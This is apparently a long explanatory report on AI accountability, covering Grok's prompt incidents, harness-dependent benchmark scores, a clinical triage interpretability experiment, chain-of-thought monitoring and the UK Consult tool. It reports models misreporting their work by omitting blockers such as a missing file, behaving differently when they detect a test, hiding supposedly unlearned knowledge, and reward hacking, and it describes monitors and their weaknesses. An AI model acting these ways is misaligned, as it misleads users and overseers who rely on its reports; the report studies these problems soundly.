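Grok replies to people on Musk's social network, X, when they mention it in a post. In mid-May 2025 it began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reprints the company's explanation that someone had changed the bot's prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, so that it would give a particular response on a political topic. According to xAI, the change bypassed its review process for prompts. The company did not name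 the person responsible or publish the wording of the change.

Users also asked Grok, which replied that a "rogue employee" had tweaked its prompts. Grok most likely put this explanation together from posts about the affair, which it could read, since a language model has no memory of anyone editing its prompt. The explanation may have been right, but it is a good example of one that sounds plausible and that nobody has shown to be faithful.

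xAI promised tighter checks and a monitoring team on duty around the clock. It also began to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, so that the public could review every change.

The published prompts were incomplete. At about 11 p.m. on 7 July, an update to code upstream of the bot began adding old instructions to its prompt. The next day Grok posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler, and at one point called itself "MechaHitler", as Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reported. xAI switched the bot off at 3:13 that afternoon, about 16 hours after the change.

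xAI published its statement late on Friday 11 July, and the web page *Groks instructies* reproduces it in full. xAI wrote that the cause was independent of the underlying language model and that its other services had kept working normally. It found the harmful lines by ablation, removing parts of a system and observing what changes. This resembles Orgad and colleagues' test of faithfulness, applied to sentences in a prompt.

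xAI traced the behaviour to three instructions. One told the bot that it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct. Another told it to pick up the tone and context of a post and reflect them in its reply, and another to answer like a human and keep the conversation engaging. As a result, when a thread already contained hateful posts, the bot matched them when it should have refused.

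On 10 July, before the statement came out, the independent researcher Simon Willison guessed in *14 posts tagged “grok”* that two lines in the published prompts had caused the trouble, including an instruction to Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. This was a sensible guess, but xAI later blamed the line about not being afraid to offend, which appeared nowhere in the history of the published prompts. xAI had been copying its prompts to GitHub by hand, and Willison argued that the public copy should update automatically whenever a new prompt goes live. Even that might have missed the July change, unless the system copied the complete text that reached the model, including whatever other code had added.

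The model itself may also have been partly to blame. Ian Bicking, whom Willison quotes, thought it credulous to blame the incident entirely on a prompt, because no such tweak would push other companies' models into racism and Nazism. Bicking did not test this, and xAI's account is still the best evidence of what changed between Monday and Tuesday. But the prompt change could have triggered the failure without being its only cause, since a model with firmer training against hateful content might not have produced it when given the same three lines. Running the old instructions on several models would show how much of the failure was specific to Grok.

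xAI did better with two smaller faults that appeared within days. It had released a new model, Grok 4, on 9 July, without a model card. When users asked for its surname, the model had none, so it searched the web and found the MechaHitler joke. When they asked what it thought about a controversial subject, it sometimes searched for Musk's opinion first. Willison and others had already noticed this, because the interface displayed the searches as the model ran them. xAI then changed the prompts and published the new lines. In this case people could see a good part of how the answer arose without any access to the weights, because the deployment had a search tool and the interface showed what it was doing.

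| | GPT-4o, April 2025 | Grok, May 2025 | Grok, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changed | The weights, through further training | The system prompt | Code that added old instructions to the prompt |
| How the change came about | A planned update | Someone bypassed review | An unintended effect of a code update |
| Public document at the time | System card for an earlier version, thin release notes | No published prompt | Published prompts without the harmful lines |
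| Published afterwards | Two statements and a promise to announce smaller updates | A short statement and the system prompts | A statement with times and the added instructions |

Better model documentation could have reduced the GPT-4o problem. Mitchell and colleagues had recommended updating the card with every release, and a new version name would have made it obvious that the old card no longer applied. Better documentation of the model would not have helped with Grok, because an accurate, up-to-date model card would have been just as accurate on 8 July as on 7 July.

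When a deployer builds on someone else's model, the answers may change because the supplier retrained the model or because one of the deployer's own staff restored an old system prompt. The person reading the output sees only that the answers are different.

### One model, different results

By 2026, developers were selling the same model under two names. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November and described them as the same underlying model. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), anyone may use Fable because it has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations that do beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use Mythos.

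Safeguards of this kind can also change which model answers. In the version of Fable 5 that Anthropic released in June, questions on certain topics went to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that this happens in under 5% of sessions on average and that the safeguards sometimes catch harmless requests. If a hospital's security officer asked Fable 5 about a flaw in the hospital's software and got a disappointing reply because a filter had sent the question to Opus 4.8, studying Fable 5's weights would not explain the reply.

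Test scores depend on the setup too, sometimes more than on the model. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to explore, work out the goal and plan. ARC Prize, the foundation behind it, tests models with two harnesses (also called scaffolds), the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. The standard harness lets the model carry forward notes it selects. The second harness, the provider adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work.

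ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results from September 2026 for both harnesses at several levels of reasoning effort, the setting for how much the model works on a problem before it acts. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes ARC Prize's November scores for the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

| Model and reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
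|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra, high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra, extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Switching from the standard harness to the adapter added at least 29 points in every row, and nearly 60 at medium effort. Going from medium to maximum effort added 24 points with the standard harness and almost nothing with the adapter. Replacing GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra added less than 8 points to the best standard score. A run at maximum effort cost about $17,000 with the adapter, compared with $26,000 with the standard harness.

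The higher score is legitimate, since people playing these games can remember what they were thinking a minute ago and it seems fair to let the model do the same. But buyers need to know which harness produced a score, and developers do not always make this easy to find out. The opening paragraph of OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the 99.9% without mentioning the adapter. The adapter also raises a problem for interpretability, because ARC Prize describes the reasoning it preserves as opaque. The model therefore does best when it relies on reasoning that outsiders cannot read.

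In a November comparison on two of OpenAI's tests, the GPT-6.2 models failed more often than GPT-6 Astra to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that instructions added in Codex substantially reduce these omissions. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers the problem under the heading "Blocker Deception" and includes a public change log.

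The benefits office could easily run into this. Suppose the software that fetches a claimant's file fails, and the model drafts the letter anyway from the general rules. If the draft doesn't mention the missing file, the caseworker will assume the letter reflects the claimant's circumstances. OpenAI's fix is in Codex, so an office that used the same model through its own software would have to write similar instructions and check that they worked.

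A scaffold that works with one model might not work with another. In a blinded experiment in 2026, researchers ran three frontier models under four scaffolds and scored 180 transcripts, an average of 15 for each pairing of model and scaffold. One scaffold was meant to make the model help users verify its answers. It raised one model's score for this help to the top of the scale but made no difference to another's.

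The researchers also examined 16 alignment benchmarks, which test whether models behave as people intend, and found that none measured whether a model helps users check its output. An office that compared models on those benchmarks would therefore learn nothing about this kind of help, which its caseworkers depend on.

Fifteen transcripts for each pairing are too few to estimate how large such effects usually are, but they show that a scaffold that works with one model may fail with another. This is a problem for anyone who wants to judge the model alone, since the scaffold made so much difference to one of the models. Deployers also can't assume that good instructions will keep working when the supplier changes the model, so the office would have to test its instructions again with each new version.

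### Recording the setup behind a score

If results depend so much on the setup, a score is hard to interpret without it. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) introduces a public tool that presents scores with their setups. The tool combines benchmark descriptions, records of individual test runs and basic facts about models. So far it covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results.

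The tool files each score under five levels: the benchmark family, any composite index that includes the benchmark, the benchmark itself, the part of the benchmark, and the metric. For example, a developer might report that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on "MATH". The tool traces this score to the accuracy that the testing company Artificial Analysis reported for the advanced part of MATH-500, one benchmark in the MATH family. Readers can then see that the score does not cover everything people call MATH.

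For each score, the tool displays four signals:

- Reproducibility: whether the report includes the settings someone would need to repeat the test, such as the prompt template, the maximum length of an answer and the temperature, which controls how much the model's answers vary.
- Completeness: how much of the recommended documentation exists.
- Provenance: whether the developer or somebody else ran the test, and known risks of the benchmark.
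- Comparability: whether setups differ between reports, and how far their scores diverge.

Researchers and policy staff can choose different views of the same record, which is sensible because they need different things from it.

Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5% of results lacked at least one of the basic settings. Where a developer and an outside tester had both reported a result, the outside tester gave 16.6% of these settings and the developer gave none. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result, so there was usually nothing to compare it with. Where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the tool's 5% threshold about half the time.

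Evaluation Cards avoid one weakness of model cards, because software gathers most of the information and nobody has to fill in another form. However, the software can collect only published information, and the figures show how little of it there is. Even a complete record would cover only the setup of a test. It would still help the benefits office see that a supplier's impressive score came from a harness with hidden memory, and ask whether the office's own software has such a harness.

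### Whether California's law would have caught either incident

California passed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, in September 2025, a few months after the Grok failures. According to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer and colleagues, the state trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and gives government bodies some power to check. New York and Illinois have followed with similar frameworks.

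Under the act, a developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. A frontier model is one that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations to train. The report, which can be a system card, covers details such as the release date, intended uses and any restrictions on use. The largest developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk.

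If the act had been in force in April 2025, OpenAI's duty to report the GPT-4o update would have depended on whether the model counted as "substantially modified". OpenAI would first have had to decide whether GPT-4o was large enough for the act to cover, and it has not published the figure. It would then have had to judge the update before release, when it still expected the change to be subtle, and would most likely have concluded that no report was due. A stricter reading would have forced OpenAI to announce the new version, which would have been useful. But it would not have revealed the flattery, because OpenAI did not test for it and the act's risk assessments address disasters rather than behavior of this kind.

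The Grok failures fall further outside the duty. Both involved changes to the instructions the model received, and an unchanged model needs no new report. The act separately requires reports of critical safety incidents, but that duty covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so offensive posts would not qualify.

California could widen the duty so that developers also had to report significant changes to a system prompt. This would help with planned changes, such as the corrective prompt that OpenAI wrote on that Sunday night, but it would have done little about Grok. Whoever changed Grok's prompt in May had already bypassed xAI's own review and would have been unlikely to report the change publicly. In July, xAI did not know that its old instructions were back in use until the bot began to repeat what it read.

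## A clinical safety experiment: finding a hazard inside a model without correcting its answer

Both Grok failures began in instructions and code that xAI's staff could read once they knew where to look. Other failures arise inside the network, where a record of prompts and documents would not show them, and these are the strongest reason to evaluate the model itself. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested how useful it is to examine a model's internal activity in a medical task. They found signs of danger in that activity that were often missing from the model's answers. They then tried four ways of using this internal information to correct the answers, and each corrected fewer than a quarter of the errors.

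### The triage task

The experiment tested language models on triage, which means sorting patients by how urgently they need help. The models read messages about patients on Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. According to the system prompt, a care coordinator had passed on the message, and the model's task was to assess whether it contained a clinical hazard and, if so, to recommend an action, such as calling 911 or contacting a doctor.

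The experiment used 400 messages. A physician wrote 200 of them, and 132 of those described hazards such as a drug interaction, an obstetric emergency or a child's overdose. The other 200 were real messages without identifying details, and 12 of those were hazardous. Three physicians labelled the messages and settled disagreements by consensus, which gave 144 hazardous messages and 256 harmless ones.

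Basu and colleagues tested two small models. Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct is a general-purpose, open-weight model from Alibaba. Steerling-8B is a model that the company Guide Labs designed to be interpretable. Qwen's replies flagged 65 of the 144 hazards (45%) and raised 40 false alarms. Steerling's replies flagged 51 (35%) and raised 78 false alarms.

### Reading the hazard from Qwen's activity

As Qwen processes a message, each of its 28 layers represents every word fragment as a list of 3,584 numbers, called activations. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on activations to find out whether they contain some piece of information. Basu and colleagues averaged the activations over each message and trained a probe on every layer to predict the physicians' label. The formula is short:

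probability of a hazard = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the averaged list of activations, w is a list of weights the probe learns, b is a constant, and σ is a function that converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. Each probe was trained on four-fifths of the messages and tested on the rest, in rotation, so that no probe scored a message it had been trained on.

The best probe, on layer 23, reached an AUROC of 98.2%, meaning that it scores a randomly chosen hazardous message above a randomly chosen harmless one 98.2% of the time. From this figure, Basu and colleagues subtracted the 45.1% of hazards that Qwen's replies had flagged, and they reported a gap of 53 percentage points between what the model "knows" and what it does.

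The figure of 53 points is too high because the two percentages measure different things. A fairer comparison uses accuracy across all 400 messages, which was 96% for the layer-23 probe and 70% for Qwen's replies, a gap of 26 points.

The way Basu and colleagues counted detections also made Qwen look worse. Software searched each reply for phrases such as "call your doctor". Qwen often advised contacting the patient's healthcare provider instead, which is sensible advice for a care coordinator, but the software counted those replies as missed hazards. With a better list of phrases, Qwen's detections rose from 65 to 105, or 73% of the hazards, and the original subtraction gave 25 points instead of 53. Half of the apparent misses were therefore the software's mistakes. A clinic that used the same software to sort messages would have overlooked those patients, even though the model had flagged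 them.

That still leaves 39 hazards that Qwen missed. The probe seems to do much better, but its task may have been easier than it appears. Most of the hazards were in messages the physician had written, most of the harmless messages were real, and the two kinds probably read differently. Labeling every physician-written message hazardous and every real one harmless would get 320 of the 400 right without any medical knowledge, compared with 281 for Qwen. Basu and colleagues report the probe's score only for both sets together, so it is unclear how much the probe relied on this shortcut. The probe on the earliest layer, before most of the network's processing, already had an AUROC of 96%, which suggests that much of the signal came fairly directly from the wording. The experiment did not include the same kind of classifier trained on the words alone, which would have shown how much the network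 added.

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that a probe shows whether information can be extracted from a model, but not whether the model uses it. This limit applies even to a perfect probe, so it is safer to conclude that Qwen's activations contained information about hazards than that Qwen knew about a hazard and kept quiet.

### Four attempts to correct the answers

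Steering means altering a model's activations while it writes, in order to push its output in a chosen direction. For the most successful attempt, Basu and colleagues averaged Qwen's activations over the 65 hazards it had caught, did the same for the 79 it had missed, and took the difference as the direction. They then added this to the activations at layer 23 while Qwen wrote new replies:

new activations = old activations + α × direction

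The number α sets the strength of the push. They called the direction a truthfulness separator vector. A second method, activation patching, used almost the same procedure at layer 22.

The third method used a sparse autoencoder, an extra network that breaks activations down into thousands of separate features. Of these, 3,695 were associated with hazards, and Basu and colleagues fixed the 20 strongest at the levels typical of hazards that Qwen had caught. The fourth method used Steerling's design, which passes part of the computation through 33,732 named concepts that a user can turn up or down. Basu and colleagues adjusted the 20 concepts most relevant to each kind of hazard.

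A useful correction has to catch missed hazards without losing the ones the model already caught. The Steerling counts in the table cover only the physician-written messages.

| Method | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling: hazard concepts turned off | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 | −8 |
| Steerling: random concepts turned off | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 | −3 |
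| Qwen: autoencoder features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 | 0 |
| Qwen: activation patching, strength 1 | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 | 0 |
| Qwen: activation patching, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 | +11 |
| Qwen: separator vector, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 | 0 |
| Qwen: separator vector, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 | +15 |

Adjusting Steerling's hazard concepts did more harm than good and was no better than adjusting random ones. Turning the hazard concepts fully off worked better than any other setting, up to fully on, which is the opposite of what one would expect from a working control. Basu and colleagues found that 99.92% of the concept values were close to zero, so the concepts contributed very little to these answers. Adjusting the autoencoder features had no effect. Later layers may have compensated for the change, or the autoencoder may have been poor because it learned from only about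 63,000 word fragments. Basu and colleagues accept that a better one might isolate hazards more effectively.

At high strength, the separator vector raised Qwen's detections from 65 to 80. Basu and colleagues ran out of computing time before testing a random direction at strength 10. At strength 5, however, a random direction caused a net loss of six detections, while the separator vector gained ten, so the effect is probably real.

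It may also be smaller than it looks. They tested the direction on the same messages they had used to calculate it. By the better count, Qwen had flagged about half of the "missed" hazards in other words, so the direction may partly separate two ways of phrasing advice. They also do not report how many harmless messages the same push would have turned into false alarms, which matters because a model that flags everything is useless for triage.

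The experiment covered one task and two models that are tiny by current standards, and it tested only corrections applied while a model is running. Basu and colleagues think that further training, or steering several layers at once, might work better. Others have already drawn broader conclusions from the experiment. People who favor approving deployments rather than models cite the 53-point gap. In *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models*, Yang (2026) treats the Steerling result as evidence that one layer of readable concepts is not enough to trace a bad output to its source. Yang wants models with several readable checkpoints, such as a customer-service agent that shows the amount of a refund before paying it.

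One model's failure at triage is weak evidence for a general claim about its design. Madsen and colleagues, who built Steerling, report that users can correct its behaviour by steering concepts. They also describe its concepts as drawn from web pages, code, mathematics and academic prose, whereas Basu and colleagues call them medical. If the collection is general, it may have lacked concepts specific enough to distinguish a dangerous drug combination from a routine prescription query.

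### What only the inside of a model can reveal

The poor corrections barely weaken the case for examining models, because the best examples supporting it involve finding a problem rather than correcting it. Several come from a tool that translates activations into ordinary text, described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026). The tool starts from two copies of the model under study, one that describes an activation in words and another that tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so the description has to include the information needed to rebuild the activation. The trained tools recovered 60–80% of the variation in the activations.

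Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, used the tool on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Early versions sometimes answered an English prompt in Russian, Arabic or another language. The tool's descriptions suggested that the model had fixed on Russian as the user's first language. This led the researchers to faulty training data, which paired prompts translated into English with replies still in the original language. If such a model had reached the benefits office, staff could have searched their system prompt and leaflets for weeks without finding the cause, whereas the developer could correct the data once for every customer.

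The tool also showed that Opus 4.6 sometimes treated a situation as a test without stating this in its output. Nobody can check this directly, so the researchers looked at whether the tool's signal varied as expected. The signal appeared more often in test transcripts than in real traffic, and less often when they made the tests more realistic.

A model that behaves well only when it detects a test would pass every behavioural test. When researchers steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 away from suspecting that it was being tested, its score for misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to 8%. Steering may therefore be reliable enough to show that a test result makes a model look better than it is, even if it is too unreliable to correct a medical answer.

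Models can also have hidden abilities. Developers sometimes use "unlearning", a kind of training meant to remove dangerous knowledge. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined models trained to unlearn material on cyberattacks and found that most of the unlearning methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A tester who only asked these models questions would see low scores and could easily conclude that the knowledge was gone.

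Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, make the argument for policing, where the stakes are much higher than in letters about rent. They take the model as their unit of analysis because its learned biases and fluent rationalisations pass into every system built on it. A police force may buy what looks like a narrow tool for summarising witness statements and get a general-purpose model packaged for that task. But they also argue that findings about such models in one operational setting transfer poorly to another, so someone still has to measure a bias's effects in each setting.

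Even a perfect log can support an unfaithful explanation of a model's answer. Suppose the benefits office had kept a log, and it showed that the chat window retrieved last year's leaflet just before it gave the woman the wrong answer about her rent supplement. The office would naturally blame the leaflet, but the model might have confused the two supplements anyway. In that case, the office's explanation would be plausible and well documented, but it would not describe what caused the error.

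The office could check without the model's weights by asking the same question many times with and without the leaflet, much as xAI removed lines from Grok's prompt. If the mistake disappeared when the leaflet was removed, that would be good evidence that the leaflet caused it. Otherwise, the office would know only that the fault lay elsewhere, possibly in the model, and could not locate it from its own records.

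Orgad and colleagues collect cases in which understanding a model brought a practical benefit. In robotics, researchers identified training demonstrations that hurt performance and got state-of-the-art results with a third of the original data. Other researchers extracted new chess concepts from AlphaZero, a program that plays better than any human, and taught them to grandmasters. Orgad and colleagues concede that such successes are a small part of the literature. They also cite a benchmark in which prompting and further training often steered language models better than interpretability methods did, which is consistent with the modest results in the triage experiment.

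### The model's own written reasoning

Many models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. This text is another output, and the model may have reached its answer in a different way. An office that cannot see the model's activations may mistake the text for a record of its internal computation.

One way to test a model's written reasoning is to alter it. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes how Lanham and colleagues cut Claude models' reasoning short, inserted mistakes and paraphrased it. If a model gives the same answer after its reasoning has been damaged, the reasoning probably did not produce the answer. In 2025, Chen and colleagues planted hints in test questions for models trained to reason at length, and found that the models often used a hint without mentioning it.

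Some later results were more encouraging. *Lie to Me* reports that Feng and colleagues found reasoning models substantially more faithful than ordinary ones, though they tried only one type of hint on one set of questions. But Meek and colleagues pointed out that reasoning can appear faithful and still leave out a factor that mattered. The caseworker might read three sound steps about household income and never learn that the claimant's address had also influenced the model.

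Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) recommended in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that developers monitor written reasoning for signs of intended misbehaviour, alongside other safeguards. They expected this monitoring to miss some cases and warned that the opportunity for it might be fragile. Monitoring has since become less dependable. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The UK's AI Security Institute also expects, in its *Technical primer* (2026), that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops.

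Written reasoning can still help the caseworker spot a mistake, such as a step that cites the wrong rule. It is much weaker evidence of why the model gave its answer, and the answer can be wrong even when the reasoning has no visible error.

### Monitors that read activations

Anthropic's interpretability team has changed its priorities, partly because of the decline of written reasoning. It used to aim mainly for a full account of how neural networks work. Writing for the team on 3 December 2026, Lindsey said it now concentrates on safety work likely to have an effect immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as catching misbehaviour during training and deployment and investigating its causes afterwards. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published a year earlier by Nanda, Engels and colleagues, describes how Google DeepMind's team had already turned from ambitious reverse-engineering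 towards specific problems.

Lindsey argues that as written reasoning reveals less, it becomes more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations directly. A tool that translates activations into text could be such a monitor, though Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found theirs especially well suited to audits.

The tool is known to confabulate. If the text given to the model mentions a royal dynasty, for example, the tool may wrongly report that it mentions a particular king. The general theme is usually right, and a claim that recurs over several neighbouring word fragments is more likely to be true. An investigator can treat each description as a lead to check, but there is no time for such checks when a monitor has to decide by itself whether to block a reply.

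Probes cost less to run and have a narrower purpose. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, found a clear internal signal that accompanies the cheating and presents its probes as a way to catch it in real time. Like the triage probe, they detect a problem but do not fix it.

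### Who can look inside and what they can do about it

All of this work requires access that most deployers, including the benefits office, lack. Basu and colleagues chose Qwen because its weights are public, and Anthropic studied its own models. Orgad and colleagues note that these methods often can't be used on the powerful models that cause the most concern.

The benefits office could switch to an open-weight model, but it would then need staff who understand the model's internals and several hundred expert-labelled cases for a probe. More realistically, the supplier would run the monitor and pass on a warning. The office would then depend on a tool it could not inspect, and perhaps nobody would have measured the tool's errors on benefits cases.

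Access alone would not be enough, because someone must also be able to act on the finding. Orgad and colleagues describe what different audiences might do with interpretability research and what each would need from it.

| Audience | Possible action | What the audience needs |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers and researchers | Select training data, remove or strengthen a behaviour | Analysis of individual training examples, methods for changing behaviour |
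| Deployment engineers | Debug failures in a particular application | Explanations of the model's errors |
| Experts in a field | Check the reasoning, improve the workflow | Explanations in terms the field uses |
| End users | Trust or override an output | A plain rationale, controls in the interface |
| Policymakers and auditors | Enforce compliance or transparency | Summaries of the whole system |

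A list of 3,695 features associated with hazards might help someone in the first row, but a nurse would need to know which sentence in the message was alarming, and an auditor would want to know how often the whole service misses an emergency. Even in a paper written for interpretability researchers, much of what people need to know goes beyond the model.

Basu and colleagues propose that a clinic could run their probe alongside Qwen and send suspicious messages to a person, instead of trying to correct Qwen. Suppose 1,000 messages arrive and 60 contain hazards, the same proportion as among the real messages in the experiment. If the probe correctly classified 96% of the hazardous messages and 96% of the harmless ones, it would flag about 58 hazards and 38 harmless messages. A nurse would read 96 messages instead of 1,000, and the probe would miss two hazards.

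That could be a great improvement on Qwen alone, but it depends on conditions the experiment did not test. The probe would have to work as well on real messages, and the experiment included only 12 real hazards by which to judge that. The nurse would have to read the flagged messages soon enough to help, and occasionally check the others for hazards the probe had missed. Basu and colleagues want regulators to ask for evidence that an interpretability tool helps people detect and correct errors, rather than assume it does because the model's design is transparent.

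One clinical success that Orgad and colleagues describe needed no access to a model's internals. Prenosil and colleagues combined GPT-4, a closed model, with rule-based software to extract data from clinical records. Radiologists could audit the results and felt they could use the system while overseeing it. Within the system, they could inspect only the readable, human-written rules around GPT-4.

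## A government consultation tool: how workflow and task affect what can be checked

The radiologists could audit GPT-4's work without seeing inside the model because they had the clinical records to compare it with. The British government relies on the same idea for Consult, a tool that sorts the public's answers to government consultations into themes. The Incubator for AI, a team of engineers in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, built Consult around GPT-4o. The department's *DSIT: Consult* (2025), the tool's entry in a public register of government algorithms, acknowledges that the model is opaque and that its conclusions are difficult to explain. The department therefore treats Consult as an aid and has people who know the subject review and relabel its output.

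### One answer's path through the tool

From March to June 2025 the Department for Work and Pensions ran a public consultation on changes to disability benefits, called Pathways to Work. One question asked how the department could help people try work without worrying about their benefits. Suppose a man with multiple sclerosis answered that he would take a part-time job as long as he could return to his old payments if it didn't work out. Suppose he also said that his last employer had refused to let him work from home.

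Consult first adds background to the question. The model then labels each answer as for or against the proposal, extracts themes from batches of answers with the same label, merges similar themes and rewords them neutrally. Officials edit the resulting list. According to an annex to the UK government's *Government Response to the Pathways to Work Consultation* (2025), they could add, modify, split or combine themes, and sometimes kept an uncommon theme because they thought it particularly important. The model then compares the man's answer with the edited list, picks every theme that applies and gives a reason for its choice.

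| Step | What people can inspect | What they can change |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The answers, the question and the prompts, which are open source | The background that accompanies the question |
| Theme proposal | A long list and a shorter one, with example answers | Nothing directly, though the developers can revise the prompts |
| Human editing | The same lists | Any theme |
| Assignment | The themes the model gave each answer | Nothing until the review |
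| Analyst review | The answer beside its themes | The themes, by ticking or unticking boxes |
| Report | Officials: a searchable dashboard. The public: counts and a summary | Officials choose the wording and emphasis |

The man's answer fits two themes in the published results, "Safety Net for Employment Trials" and "Employer Accountability for Disabled Workers". If the model assigned only the first, a reviewer who opened his answer could tick the second. The model's stated reason may not reflect how it chose the theme, as with any explanation a model writes about itself. But the reviewer doesn't need that reason to judge the match, because she has the man's words and the list of themes on one screen.

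A reviewer may never open a particular answer. The evaluators' reviewers covered at most 6,200 of the 12,526 answers to the question that drew the most concern, which was about people who would lose Personal Independence Payment (PIP), a disability benefit. Yet the Department for Work and Pensions wrote in its account of the method that "each response was individually reviewed" for themes. It mentions Consult a few lines later, but many readers will assume that a person read every answer.

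### How closely Consult agrees with people

Most of the evaluations use an F1 score, which gives credit for partial matches. For a single answer, the formula is:

F1 = 2 × shared themes / (2 × shared themes + themes only Consult chose + themes only the reviewer chose)

If Consult assigned one theme to the man's answer and the reviewer added the other, the score would be 2 / (2 + 0 + 1), or 0.67, where 1 means complete agreement. Evaluators average the scores over all answers.

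The register entry describes an early test on a past consultation. Makinson, Lowe and colleagues' *Consult Evaluation* (2025) reports the first live test, on a Scottish Government consultation about non-surgical cosmetic procedures. The UK government's press release *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* gives results for the Independent Water Commission, which reviewed the water industry in England and Wales. The Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) of Pathways to Work reports the largest test, in which 125 people took part.

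| Consultation | Design | Consult and people | People and each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past consultation, 2024 | Two officials and a supervisor, 200 answers to each of three questions | 62% match with the supervisor's themes | Officials matched the supervisor 70–73% of the time and each other 62% |
| Scottish cosmetic procedures | About 2,000 responses, one reviewer per answer | F1 0.76; 60% of answers unchanged | Not measured (0.81 in an earlier test) |
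| Water Commission | Two groups of experts | F1 0.79 and 0.82 | F1 0.74 |
| Pathways to Work | 17,000 answers with two reviewers, then 70,738 with one | F1 0.816; 73% unchanged | F1 0.710; 65% identical |

The scores are encouraging, but they do not establish the government's conclusion that Consult is at least as accurate as people, because in the Scottish and Pathways tests the reviewers started from Consult's own choices. Two reviewers who separately correct the same answers will often differ more from each other than either differs from Consult. If each reviewer independently leaves 73% of answers unchanged, both will leave the same answer unchanged only about 53% of the time (0.73 × 0.73), and they will agree on the rest only when they happen to make the same change. Agreement of 65% between reviewers is therefore about what one would expect whether or not Consult sorts as well as a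 person. The result does suggest that Consult seldom makes mistakes so obvious that both reviewers correct them in the same way.

The two Pathways scores also come from different rounds, and policy experts gave further feedback on the themes in between, which may have made a large difference. In a separate test on answers from a campaign, Consult scored about 0.46 and 0.42 against two sets of reviewers, who scored 0.48 against each other. In the next round it scored 0.86 against a single reviewer. The Incubator for AI reports no change of model between the rounds. Clearer themes probably explain much of the improvement, although the second round also used fewer answers and perhaps less exacting reviewers. Nobody measured how well two people agreed in that round, so the 0.86 can't be compared with a human score.

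The press release compares how often Consult agreed with at least one of the two water groups (almost 83% of the time) with how often the groups agreed with each other (55%). This comparison is weaker because Consult had two chances to find a match and each group had only one.

### Whether reviewers really check

Human review was clearly not always a formality in the Scottish test, despite the common objection that people click through whatever the machine proposes. Reviewers changed the themes of 40% of answers, adding a theme 1,671 times and removing one 763 times. They gave more attention to long, difficult answers. Answers reviewed in under five seconds averaged 12 words and 0.07 changes, while those that took over a minute averaged 138 words and 1.1 changes. The pattern was weaker in Pathways to Work, where the median review took 19 seconds, compared with 23 in Scotland.

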